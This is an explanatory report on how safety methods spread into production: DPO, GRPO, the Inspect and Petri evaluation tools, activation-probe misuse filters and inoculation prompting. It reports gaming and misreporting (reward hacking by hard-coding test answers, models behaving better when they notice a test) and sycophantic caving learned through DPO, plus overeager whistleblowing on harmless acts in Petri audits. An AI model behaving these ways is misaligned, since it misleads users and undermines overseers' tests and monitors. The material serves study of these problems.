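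Another weakness of DPO is that the replies it trains on usually come from other models or from an earlier version of the model being trained, so the model gets no feedback on its own new mistakes. Christiano's team had roughly the same problem with Pong in 2017. Meta addressed it by repeatedly collecting fresh comparisons. Another remedy is *online DPO*, in which the model writes new replies throughout training and a judge picks the better and worse ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, compares online DPO with the standard version on an 8-billion-parameter model. The first test in the table, IFEval, checks whether replies obey instructions such as a word limit, and Multi-IF does the same over several turns of conversation.

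| Training after the imitation stage | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Ordinary DPO did much worse than reinforcement learning here, while online DPO nearly matched it. But online DPO loses some of the simplicity that made DPO popular. The Apertus team generated 12 replies to every prompt and used a third of the machines in the run only to judge the replies.

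DPO can also teach unintended behavior. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by saying it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards.

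The preference data contained no examples of such caving in. Out of about 260,000 pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the correction was reasonable. But for roughly half of the pairs, Ai2 had used delta learning, a shortcut that always treats a large model's reply as preferred and a small model's reply as rejected. The large model caved in 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model on whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, which apparently included this tendency, although it was not visible in any single pair.

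When Blank and colleagues then trained on the delta-learning pairs alone, the rate was 35 percent. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies were the preferred ones, lowered it to 0.6 percent. Six other methods that contrast good and bad replies had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while training the model to imitate the preferred replies had less than half DPO's effect. The choice of data also mattered. In Ai2's earlier Tulu 3, where a GPT model had judged replies from many models, the DPO stage slightly reduced caving in.

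### GRPO and checkable tasks

By late 2024, developers were turning to a kind of reinforcement learning that needs no human preferences. If a program can check the answer to a task, such as a math problem or code with tests, it can supply the reward. Such a check is also much harder to fool than a learned reward model.

The most popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the program scores each of them. The *advantage* of a reply determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

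advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a math problem eight times and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

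GRPO compares replies within a group instead of using PPO's value model, so it keeps one model fewer in memory. If a program can check the answers, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either. Like DPO, it made training cheaper and needed little code, and other groups adopted it from DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek is a company, but it sold nothing to the developers who adopted GRPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model was trained on, used imitation, DPO and GRPO as its three examples of realistic post-training.

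Developers still use DPO after this change, but in a smaller role. Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a pleasant letter, have no answer that a program can check. Ai2's recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) has three stages: imitation, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Ai2 reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) that reinforcement learning consistently gave better results when it started from a model that had been through DPO than from one trained only by imitation.

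Other developers run DPO after reinforcement learning. Mistral did so in *Ministral 3* (2026), using the online version to improve the models' conversation. The Apertus team did the same and found that reinforcement learning had made its 70-billion-parameter model terse. Preference training roughly doubled the length of its answers and raised its AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4. Small projects still use ordinary DPO. *Limite 1B* (2026), published in November, describes a single pass over about 18,000 preference pairs, followed by further training.

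Some leading open models do not use DPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 alternate between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, considered DPO for open-ended questions but chose GRPO with a reward model, because the feedback would then apply to the model's own replies. *Rufus-Air* took some of its prompts from the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022.

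### The inventors' grants and companies

The Stanford group paid for its work with grants and fellowships. Rafailov and colleagues thanked four supporters, none of them an AI safety program: the US Office of Naval Research, two Stanford programs that jointly ran a seed-grant scheme on generative AI in education, and a Stanford foundation-model center that supplied some of the computing.

Two of the three professors who supervised the research later co-founded companies. Chelsea Finn's company, Physical Intelligence, develops AI for controlling robots, and Stefano Ermon's, Inception, builds language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Both companies have raised money from investors, but neither sells DPO. An evaluator could credit the DPO grants with those investments only by counting everything the inventors did afterwards. Mistral and Meta owed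 the group nothing for using the method, and DPO itself appears to have attracted no follow-on funding.

### Whether DPO counts as safety research

DPO's inventors described control over a model's behavior as crucial to building AI that is safe as well as capable, and developers use the method for safety. In the Apertus project, the preference-training stage raised scores on safety tests by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger. In Ai2's tests of Tulu 2, DPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's share of toxic outputs from 7 percent to 0.5 percent.

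But nothing in the loss function favors safe behavior. A developer who swaps the preferred and rejected replies trains the opposite behavior with the same code, as the Olmo 3 experiment showed with giving in to users. In the Stanford experiments, GPT-4 compared dialogue replies only on helpfulness, although the training data also covered harmlessness.

Zephyr is the best evidence against counting every use of DPO as safety work. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they focused on helpfulness and had not considered whether the model produced harmful outputs. When Ivison and colleagues tested it, 64 percent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 0.5 percent for their own model of the same size. Both teams used DPO with essentially the same settings and preference data, so the difference must have come mostly from the models they started with or the text those models were trained to imitate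 before DPO.

DPO is more accurately described as a general training method with safety uses. A funder could reasonably count teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work, but not making a chatbot's answers longer and more pleasant. Published recipes often mix data for both purposes in one dataset, which makes the safety share hard to measure. The same objection applies to much commercial use of RLHF, though RLHF's inventors at least set out to solve a safety problem.

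The low cost also helps people with bad intentions who want to strip the refusals from a free model. They need pairs of replies in which the harmful one is preferred, and a training run the size of Zephyr's takes 32 to 64 hours of GPU time. The largest developers could already afford RLHF, so DPO probably helped small groups most, including some that gave safety little attention.

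## Free evaluation tools: Inspect and Petri

DPO can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the data, so the result needs testing. An *evaluation* gives a model a set of tasks and scores what it does. Many testing groups used to write their own software for this. Some have since switched to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released for free in May 2024. Anthropic released a second free tool, Petri, in October 2025. Both have spread to other organizations. Finding out who runs the tests is easier than finding out whether a developer has ever changed a model because of one.

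### One simple evaluation in Inspect

An early edition of the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, introduces it with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that another person can believe something false. The example program is less than 20 lines long.

An Inspect evaluation starts with a *dataset*, a table of questions and their correct answers. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater. The correct answer is the pantry, but it would be the bucket if the question were about Noah, who didn't see the move.

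The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. Here it prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticize and improve its answer. A solver can also let the model act. In a hacking exercise from the current documentation, the UK AI Security Institute gives a model a command line on an isolated machine and three attempts to find a hidden piece of text.

The *scorer* compares the model's answer with the correct one. A model might reply that Hannah will check the pantry because she put the sweater there, which is right but doesn't match the single word in the table. The scorer therefore uses a model to judge whether the reply agrees with the correct answer. Unless the user names a different grader, the model being tested grades its own answers.

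Inspect saves the results in a log, and a viewer displays each question with the model's reply and its score, so anyone who doubts the total can read the individual answers. Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, and users can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

### Who uses Inspect

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, had built its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it dropped that framework for Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that the group would lose some control over the design, wait longer for features it wanted, and perhaps spend weeks converting its old tests. In return, it expected features that would have taken months to build, such as secure places to run agents.

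METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, built its own evaluation tool, Vivaria, in 2023. On Vivaria's page, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects. It moved its best-known measurement to Inspect in January 2026 and has built a platform for large test runs on top of Inspect.

The UK AI Security Institute, which created Inspect, uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models. Its June 2026 post, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect too, without naming them. One is probably the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on a copy from Inspect Evals, a free library of ready-made tests. An employee of the UK institute pointed this out in support of a 2025 funding request by Arcadia Impact, the London nonprofit that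 ran the library at the time.

The evidence that developers use Inspect is weaker. When the UK AI Security Institute launched Inspect Evals in November 2024, it said frontier AI companies had contributed to Inspect, but again didn't name them. Inspect Evals includes capability tests from Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show that DeepMind runs Inspect on its own models.

### Why a shared tool gains value

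Each new user of an evaluation tool makes it more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. By contrast, a developer that copied DPO's loss function from the paper in 2023 got nearly all of the benefit whether or not anyone else used it. Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its tests for partners who used other software, but if both sides use Inspect, one can send the other a test that runs immediately. Users also report bugs, and an engineer at the British institute said that reports from users of Inspect Evals had guided the development of Inspect itself.

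Inspect Evals had more than 70 tests in July 2025, more than 90 that September and more than 200 by June 2026. Volunteers wrote many of them, some in groups that worked for five weeks under a project manager.

The other benefit is comparable results. Two programs can give the same model different scores on the same questions. The nonprofit EleutherAI began an older free tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, in 2020, mainly for question-and-answer tests. In 2023 Hugging Face used it for a public leaderboard of open models, and people noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the largest LLaMA scored about 49 percent with the harness and 64 percent with the exam's original code. The original code checked which of the letters A to D had the highest probability under the model, while the harness compared the probabilities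 of the full written answers. EleutherAI then revised its version of the test.

METR's switch allowed a closer comparison of this kind. The group measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) ran the same tasks on five models with both tools.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | With Inspect (minutes) |
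|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Most of these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The Inspect figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 437 minutes. But GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. METR suspects the cause is the *scaffold*, the software that prompts the model and passes it the results of its actions. With an updated set of tasks, the tools gave nearly identical results for the three models tested, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The choice of tool therefore seems to matter less for METR's tasks than it did for MMLU, though a tool can still favor some models.

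Using the same tool doesn't guarantee matching results. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals checked whether each new test came within 5 percent of its published result. They often found larger gaps, because the original researchers hadn't published settings such as how much randomness the model's answers had.

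### How Petri audits a model

Inspect runs a test written out in advance. With Petri, a researcher writes only a short description of a situation, and an AI model called the *auditor* improvises a setting and plays the people in it. The model under test is the *target*. A third model, the *judge*, reads the finished conversation and scores it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing. The description might make the target an assistant at a fictional company, give it a routine job such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and place incriminating papers deep in the files. The auditor writes the target's instructions, sends it messages as its boss, and invents tools such as an email program. When the target tries to read an email, the auditor makes up the contents. If the target refuses to cooperate, the auditor can return to an earlier point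 in the conversation and try another approach.

The judge then scores the conversation for traits such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The current version has 38 scoring scales. According to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, each score is between 1 and 10 and comes with a written reason that cites particular messages. A full run of more than 170 situations, with up to 30 turns each, usually takes a few hours.

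For Petri's release in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 frontier models in 111 situations and scored the results from 0 to 1. Its chart of average scores for "misaligned behavior" shows 13 of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had the lowest score at about 0.15, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored very slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored between about 0.42 and 0.44. Average scores for deception were much lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at about 0.07, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.01.

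These averages depend on which situations the researchers chose, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use. Individual conversations can be more informative. In the whistleblowing tests, some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Models reported far less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, with GPT-5's average falling from about 0.25 to under 0.05.

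### Models that notice the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's first-place ranking harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two ways to make tests harder for models to recognize. Researchers rewrote the situations with more realistic details, and another model checked each of the auditor's moves and requested a rewrite if it seemed implausible. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of about 47 percent. But the more realistic versions hid the opportunities for bad behavior among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them, so a low score for bad behavior may mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

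The new version had 181 situations. Anthropic used auditors from two developers and judges from three to limit the influence of any one company's models. This produced 1,086 scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and newer models generally did better than older ones. Some of that improvement could come from models recognizing the test, since recent Claude models still mentioned the test more often than Google's did.

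In later work on Petri, Anthropic measured realism by how often an AI judge mistook a Petri conversation for a genuine one. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would make this mistake about half the time. In tests of whether coding agents cheat at their tasks, the judge made it 4.6 percent of the time, and 32.8 percent when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. Petri's third version has an add-on, Dish, that tests a model inside the software its real users would have.

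### Testing a model and changing it

When Anthropic released the third version of Petri, it reported that the tool had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Petri*, an online summary of the tool. The UK AI Security Institute used an early copy in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Research fellows have used Petri to study how models recognize tests and how they game their training.

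In all of these cases, people used Petri to find out how a model behaves. Anthropic's announcements don't mention changing a model because of a Petri score. The company may well have done so, since a developer that finds its model encouraging users' delusions has an obvious reason to retrain it. The British institute, METR and Apollo can't retrain another company's model, so their results matter only if a developer or government acts on them. Inspect and Petri are therefore borderline cases of production use, even though their users are better documented than those of most training methods.

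### Who keeps the tools running

JJ Allaire created Inspect at the UK AI Security Institute and later founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops Inspect with the institute. Anthropic handed its tool Petri, which runs on Inspect, to Meridian Labs, IT Brief New Zealand reported in May 2026. Anthropic wanted other developers to see Petri's results as neutral, which was difficult while a competitor owned the test. Meridian Labs now works on Petri with the institute's red team, the staff who try to provoke bad behavior from models.

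Inspect Evals shows how little money such a project may have. Arcadia Impact had managed it since January 2025 under contracts with the British institute, and had done about £110,000 of work by that September. It asked for enough money to double its staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. The next contract, £53,000 for three months, paid for the equivalent of only 1.2, partly because the sum now had to cover a 20 percent sales tax. Arcadia calculated that it would have less than two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and proposed changes promptly.

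It turned to Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, and raised $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Inspect has also benefited from small grants. One recipient reported on Manifund that a project planned for two months had lasted seven and produced 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related tools.

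Nanda had himself written and maintained TransformerLens, a free library for studying what happens inside a language model. Researchers can use it to record a model's internal numbers as it processes a text, or alter them and see how the output changes. He had used a private tool for this at Anthropic, and wrote his own after leaving because the public tools frustrated him. Joseph Bloom and then Bryce Meyer later took over maintaining the library, which has relied on grants and volunteers. New families of models often need extra code before TransformerLens can load them, so the library falls behind if nobody has time to write that code. TRL has a steadier arrangement because a company that benefits from it pays for its upkeep.

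Some companies sell evaluation instead. Judgment Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI agents, raised two rounds of venture capital in quick succession, according to Palazzolo's *Why Lightspeed Backed This Agent Evaluation Startup's Back-to-Back Rounds*. A count of private follow-on funding would capture that kind of success, but it would credit Inspect Evals with just $50,000 in donations from 2025, when testers for the British and American governments were using it. The shortage of money also affected those testers, who complained to Arcadia about crashes and undetected errors. Some repeated its quality checks because they didn't trust the tests. A company with paying customers would have had more reason, and probably more staff, to fix these problems.

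### The drawbacks of free, shared tests

When many groups depend on one maintainer, its problems affect them all. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library can become a single point of failure and can spread a mistake in one test to everyone who runs it. To save money, their contributors often checked new tests on only part of the data, spending at most $100, so they could miss rare errors. Tests can also break when no one has changed them, as happened when an update to Hugging Face's software stopped some from working.

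As with trlX, anyone could take over Inspect's code if Meridian Labs and the institute stopped work, though a successor would still have to pay programmers. The London nonprofit Generality Labs has already taken over maintaining Inspect Evals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released November 23. The project accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Others can list their tests in a public register, but the quality checks there are "fairly minimal", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

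Public tests can also leak into training data, and a model trained on a test's questions and answers can get a high score by remembering them. Keeping the questions private would prevent this, but then outsiders can't easily repeat the test, and Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to give trusted groups access. Petri is less exposed to memorized answers because the auditor writes a new conversation each time. As a result, two runs of the same situation can differ a good deal. A model might also still learn to recognize the published situations.

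A free tool also doesn't oblige anyone to publish their results. A developer can run many tests on an unreleased model and report only some of them. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic chose the situations and the scales, and its own newest model came first. Outsiders can repeat that trial on any model they can access, and Meridian Labs, not Anthropic, now controls the tool. But Anthropic still decides which of its own results to publish, and has a larger internal audit that outsiders can't run.

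## Activation probes: from academic method to Gemini's misuse filters

Evaluations show how a model behaves in situations testers thought of. Once the public can use the model, its developer also has to watch for people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. A second language model can read every conversation, but that is expensive. The first filters of this kind that Anthropic described raised its computing costs by 23.7 percent, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

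An *activation probe* does much of the same work with very little extra computation, because it reads internal numbers the model has already computed. Two researchers published the technique in 2016 as a way to study neural networks. In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Google had put probes into public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to detect misuse. Google could use the idea for free, but it had to do and fund the extensive engineering needed to make probes reliable.

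### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which reflect a good deal of what the text means. A linear probe takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score for that token. It then averages the scores over the whole prompt:

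score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−score)), which also converts reward gaps into probabilities in RLHF, then gives the estimated probability that the request is harmful. To train the probe without changing the language model, a developer collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

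Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are three, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A prompt has three tokens:

- (1, 0.2, 0.4) scores 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2
- (0.1, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0
- (2, 0.5, 1) scores 4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 4

The average is 2, and adding b gives 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73 percent. If the developer has set the threshold at 50 percent, the probe flags the prompt.

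The model computes the activations anyway to write its reply, so the probe adds only these few multiplications. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimated the computation for Gemma 3, a free Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

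### From diagnostic tool to safety monitor

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a network holds at each layer. If a weighted sum of a layer's activations can separate two kinds of input, the layer must contain information that distinguishes them. By 2024, other researchers had built probes to detect hazardous information and false statements. It was unclear how well these probes would work on text unlike their training data, and in 2024 one group showed that some earlier probes for false statements failed simple tests on such text.

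McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. This category is broader than misuse, since it includes people asking for medical advice. They trained the probes on the activations of a free Meta model with 70 billion parameters, using conversations made up by GPT-4o, then tested them on six datasets from other sources, including doctors' notes and mental-health discussions.

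The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters did about as well, but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

An average like this can hide a serious weakness. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. One probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency". The team therefore recommended using probes as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases.

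Anthropic had tried something similar in 2025 on requests for help making biological weapons. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier about 2 percent the size of the monitored model. Probes that averaged over all tokens did worse than a classifier 0.6 percent the size of the model, partly because a dangerous request may be a small part of a long prompt. The better version kept a running average that favored recent tokens and used its highest value. Using it as a first filter cut the cost of the whole system by more than ten times with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic had not yet tested these probes against people trying to get past them.

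### Long prompts at Google

Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very much like questions from people who defend computer systems and somewhat like ordinary programming. Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts, and then tested them on long ones as well.

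The published designs did badly on the long prompts. Averaging fails because it dilutes a few high scores. If the three tokens from the earlier example were part of a 300-token prompt and all the others scored zero, the average would drop from 2 to 0.02 and the probability from 73 to 27 percent.

The table gives error rates in percent. The last column combines these tests with several others, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

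| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
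| New probe chosen by the team | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| New probe found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token in the average. It did well on short prompts but missed 88 percent of the long attacks. Anthropic's running average caught nearly all of those, but also flagged about one in seven harmless long prompts.

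Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed most of the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to write software to move them in and out. The team also looked for probes they could train on short examples and still use on long prompts. The design they chose takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. If the three suspicious tokens in the example stood together, even a plain average over the highest-scoring stretch would be 0.6 instead of 0.02, however long the prompt was.

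The team found another design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. Its best one did about as well as the researchers' own, with no statistically significant difference.

The linear probes may have had an unfair disadvantage in these comparisons. When Kramár and colleagues repeated the work on academic datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a standard version from earlier research. They attributed the gap to training settings that suited larger probes. On the same datasets, the existing attention probe did about as well as the new designs, which were mainly useful for the very long prompts that Gemini receives.

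### Adding a language model for the doubtful cases

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had a slightly lower weighted error than any single probe but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The team then combined the two, using the probe's score to decide clear cases in either direction and Flash to judge only the rest.

The combination did better than either method alone, probably because the two make different mistakes. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8 percent of the prompts. Another setting cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still had a lower error. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the ranking could change with more data. The team also found that its improvements did little against attackers who adapt to the defense, which is a good reason to treat probes as one safeguard among several.

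Kramár and colleagues wrote that their findings had "informed" the probes that Google put into public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence of production use because it comes from the company that runs the model. But "informed" is too vague to show which of these designs Gemini uses.

### Where Google's ideas came from

Several of the parts came from outside Google. The linear probe came from Alain and Bengio, the running average from Anthropic, and the idea of keeping the highest average over a short stretch of text from McKenzie and colleagues. LASR Labs, a research program, funded the first authors of the McKenzie paper. Google's chosen design combines the highest-average rule with the attention probe, which other researchers had published in 2025. Anthropic and McKenzie's group had each combined probes with language models before Google did.

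Researchers, as well as papers, connected these groups. McKenzie's team thanked Arthur Conmy, who proposed the Gemini project, for advice. Before working on the Gemini paper, Bilal Chughtai had worked with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research on probes for detecting deception. Joshua Engels had worked on the paper that introduced the attention probe.

It is hard to say how much the outside research sped up Google's work on probes. Google's team included experienced interpretability researchers, such as Neel Nanda, who could probably have come up with most of the ideas themselves. Kramár and colleagues also point out that taking the maximum over short stretches of text was already an established way to classify documents, with examples from 2011 and 2014. LASR Labs' contribution may have been to show that this worked for probes, which would have saved Google some experiments.

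### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's newer filter works much like Google's combined system. A linear probe reads all of the model's layers and sends suspicious conversations to a classifier built on a small Claude model. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores.

In December 2025, Anthropic tried the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues called this a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic on for further checks, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal, compared with the 0.38 percent that the first version had refused. Anthropic reported that the filter added about 1 percent to computation, down from 23.7 percent. Testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours of trying to break the filter.

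The shadow trial is a borderline case of production use, but Anthropic soon went further. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes for detecting cyber misuse, which measure activations while the model writes its answer. The company's enforcement staff would use the results. Anthropic said it might also start blocking malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security work.

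Later in 2026, OpenAI also reported, in its system card for GPT-5.6, adding "activation classifiers" to two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, to watch for sensitive topics. The classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests get blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

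Three frontier developers reported using probes with their own models within about a year of the NeurIPS study's preprint, which appeared in June 2025. The study may not have caused all three decisions, because Anthropic was working on probes at about the same time, and Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing had published tests of probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

### What the adopter paid for

Probes took far more work to adopt than DPO, even though their basic formula fits on one line. The Gemini paper has seven authors, who thanked 15 other people for adding probes to the production system. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labeled examples of attacks and of harmless questions that resemble them. The team trained each main probe design 100 times from different random starting points and ran its long-prompt tests across many machines. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic.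 Neither Google nor Anthropic has published what the work cost.

Some of this resembles the implementation details missing from RLHF papers, but much of it was new research into problems the inventors never had. McKenzie's group had no million-token prompts to handle and no live users who would be annoyed by false alarms.

Google and Anthropic put dozens of skilled employees on probes, which they would hardly have done without expecting a benefit. This partly answers the objection that free adoption is weak evidence of a method's value because a developer risks so little by trying it. The benefit was partly commercial, since probes make a filter much cheaper to run. A count of follow-on funding for LASR Labs would not include this spending, because the two companies spent the money on their own systems.

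More money for LASR Labs wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a team needs Gemini's activations and samples of its users' requests to finish a probe for Gemini, and only Google can provide those. By contrast, an ARPA-E team with a working battery can, in principle, raise enough money to build its own factory.

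## Inoculation prompting: from research fellows' papers to Claude's training

Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model learns, unlike probes, which are used to monitor a finished model for misuse. It takes almost no effort to try. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompts that asks for the behavior it doesn't want, then leaves the sentence out when people use the model. Two groups made up mostly of research fellows, trainees and nonprofit staff published the method in October 2025, and by February 2026 Anthropic was using it to train Claude. But Anthropic had sponsored one of the groups, so the method didn't have to spread as far as DPO did.

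### Asking for the cheat

Developers often train models on coding problems and score the answers with tests. A program can pass a test without solving the problem. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and the only test checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The answer in the training data is a function that always returns 2, which passes the test but is wrong for 15.

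Suppose a user wants a function that picks the first element of each list in a collection, and supplies a test whose expected result is [1, 3]. The model writes a function that always returns [1, 3]. A model that learns to imitate many answers like this will cheat on new problems too.

To inoculate the model, the developer keeps the cheating answers but adds an instruction to every training prompt that says the code should work only on the provided test case and fail on all other inputs. When users later prompt the model without that instruction, it writes a function that actually picks out the first elements. The model still learns something useful from the cheating answers, such as how to respond to a request with working Python.

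### Why this might work

Training on an example changes a model more when the model gave that example a low probability. Suppose a model would cheat on 1 percent of ordinary prompts, but on 60 percent of prompts that ask it to. The loss on a cheating answer, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, is 4.6 without the request and 0.5 with it. With the request, the model has much less to learn from the answer, so training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general.

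If this is right, prompts that produce the bad behavior before training should work best as inoculation. In four of the cases they checked, Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 between how strongly a prompt produced the behavior beforehand and how well it worked as inoculation. The pattern did not hold in a fifth case, where the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made that model cheat, yet some still worked as inoculation.

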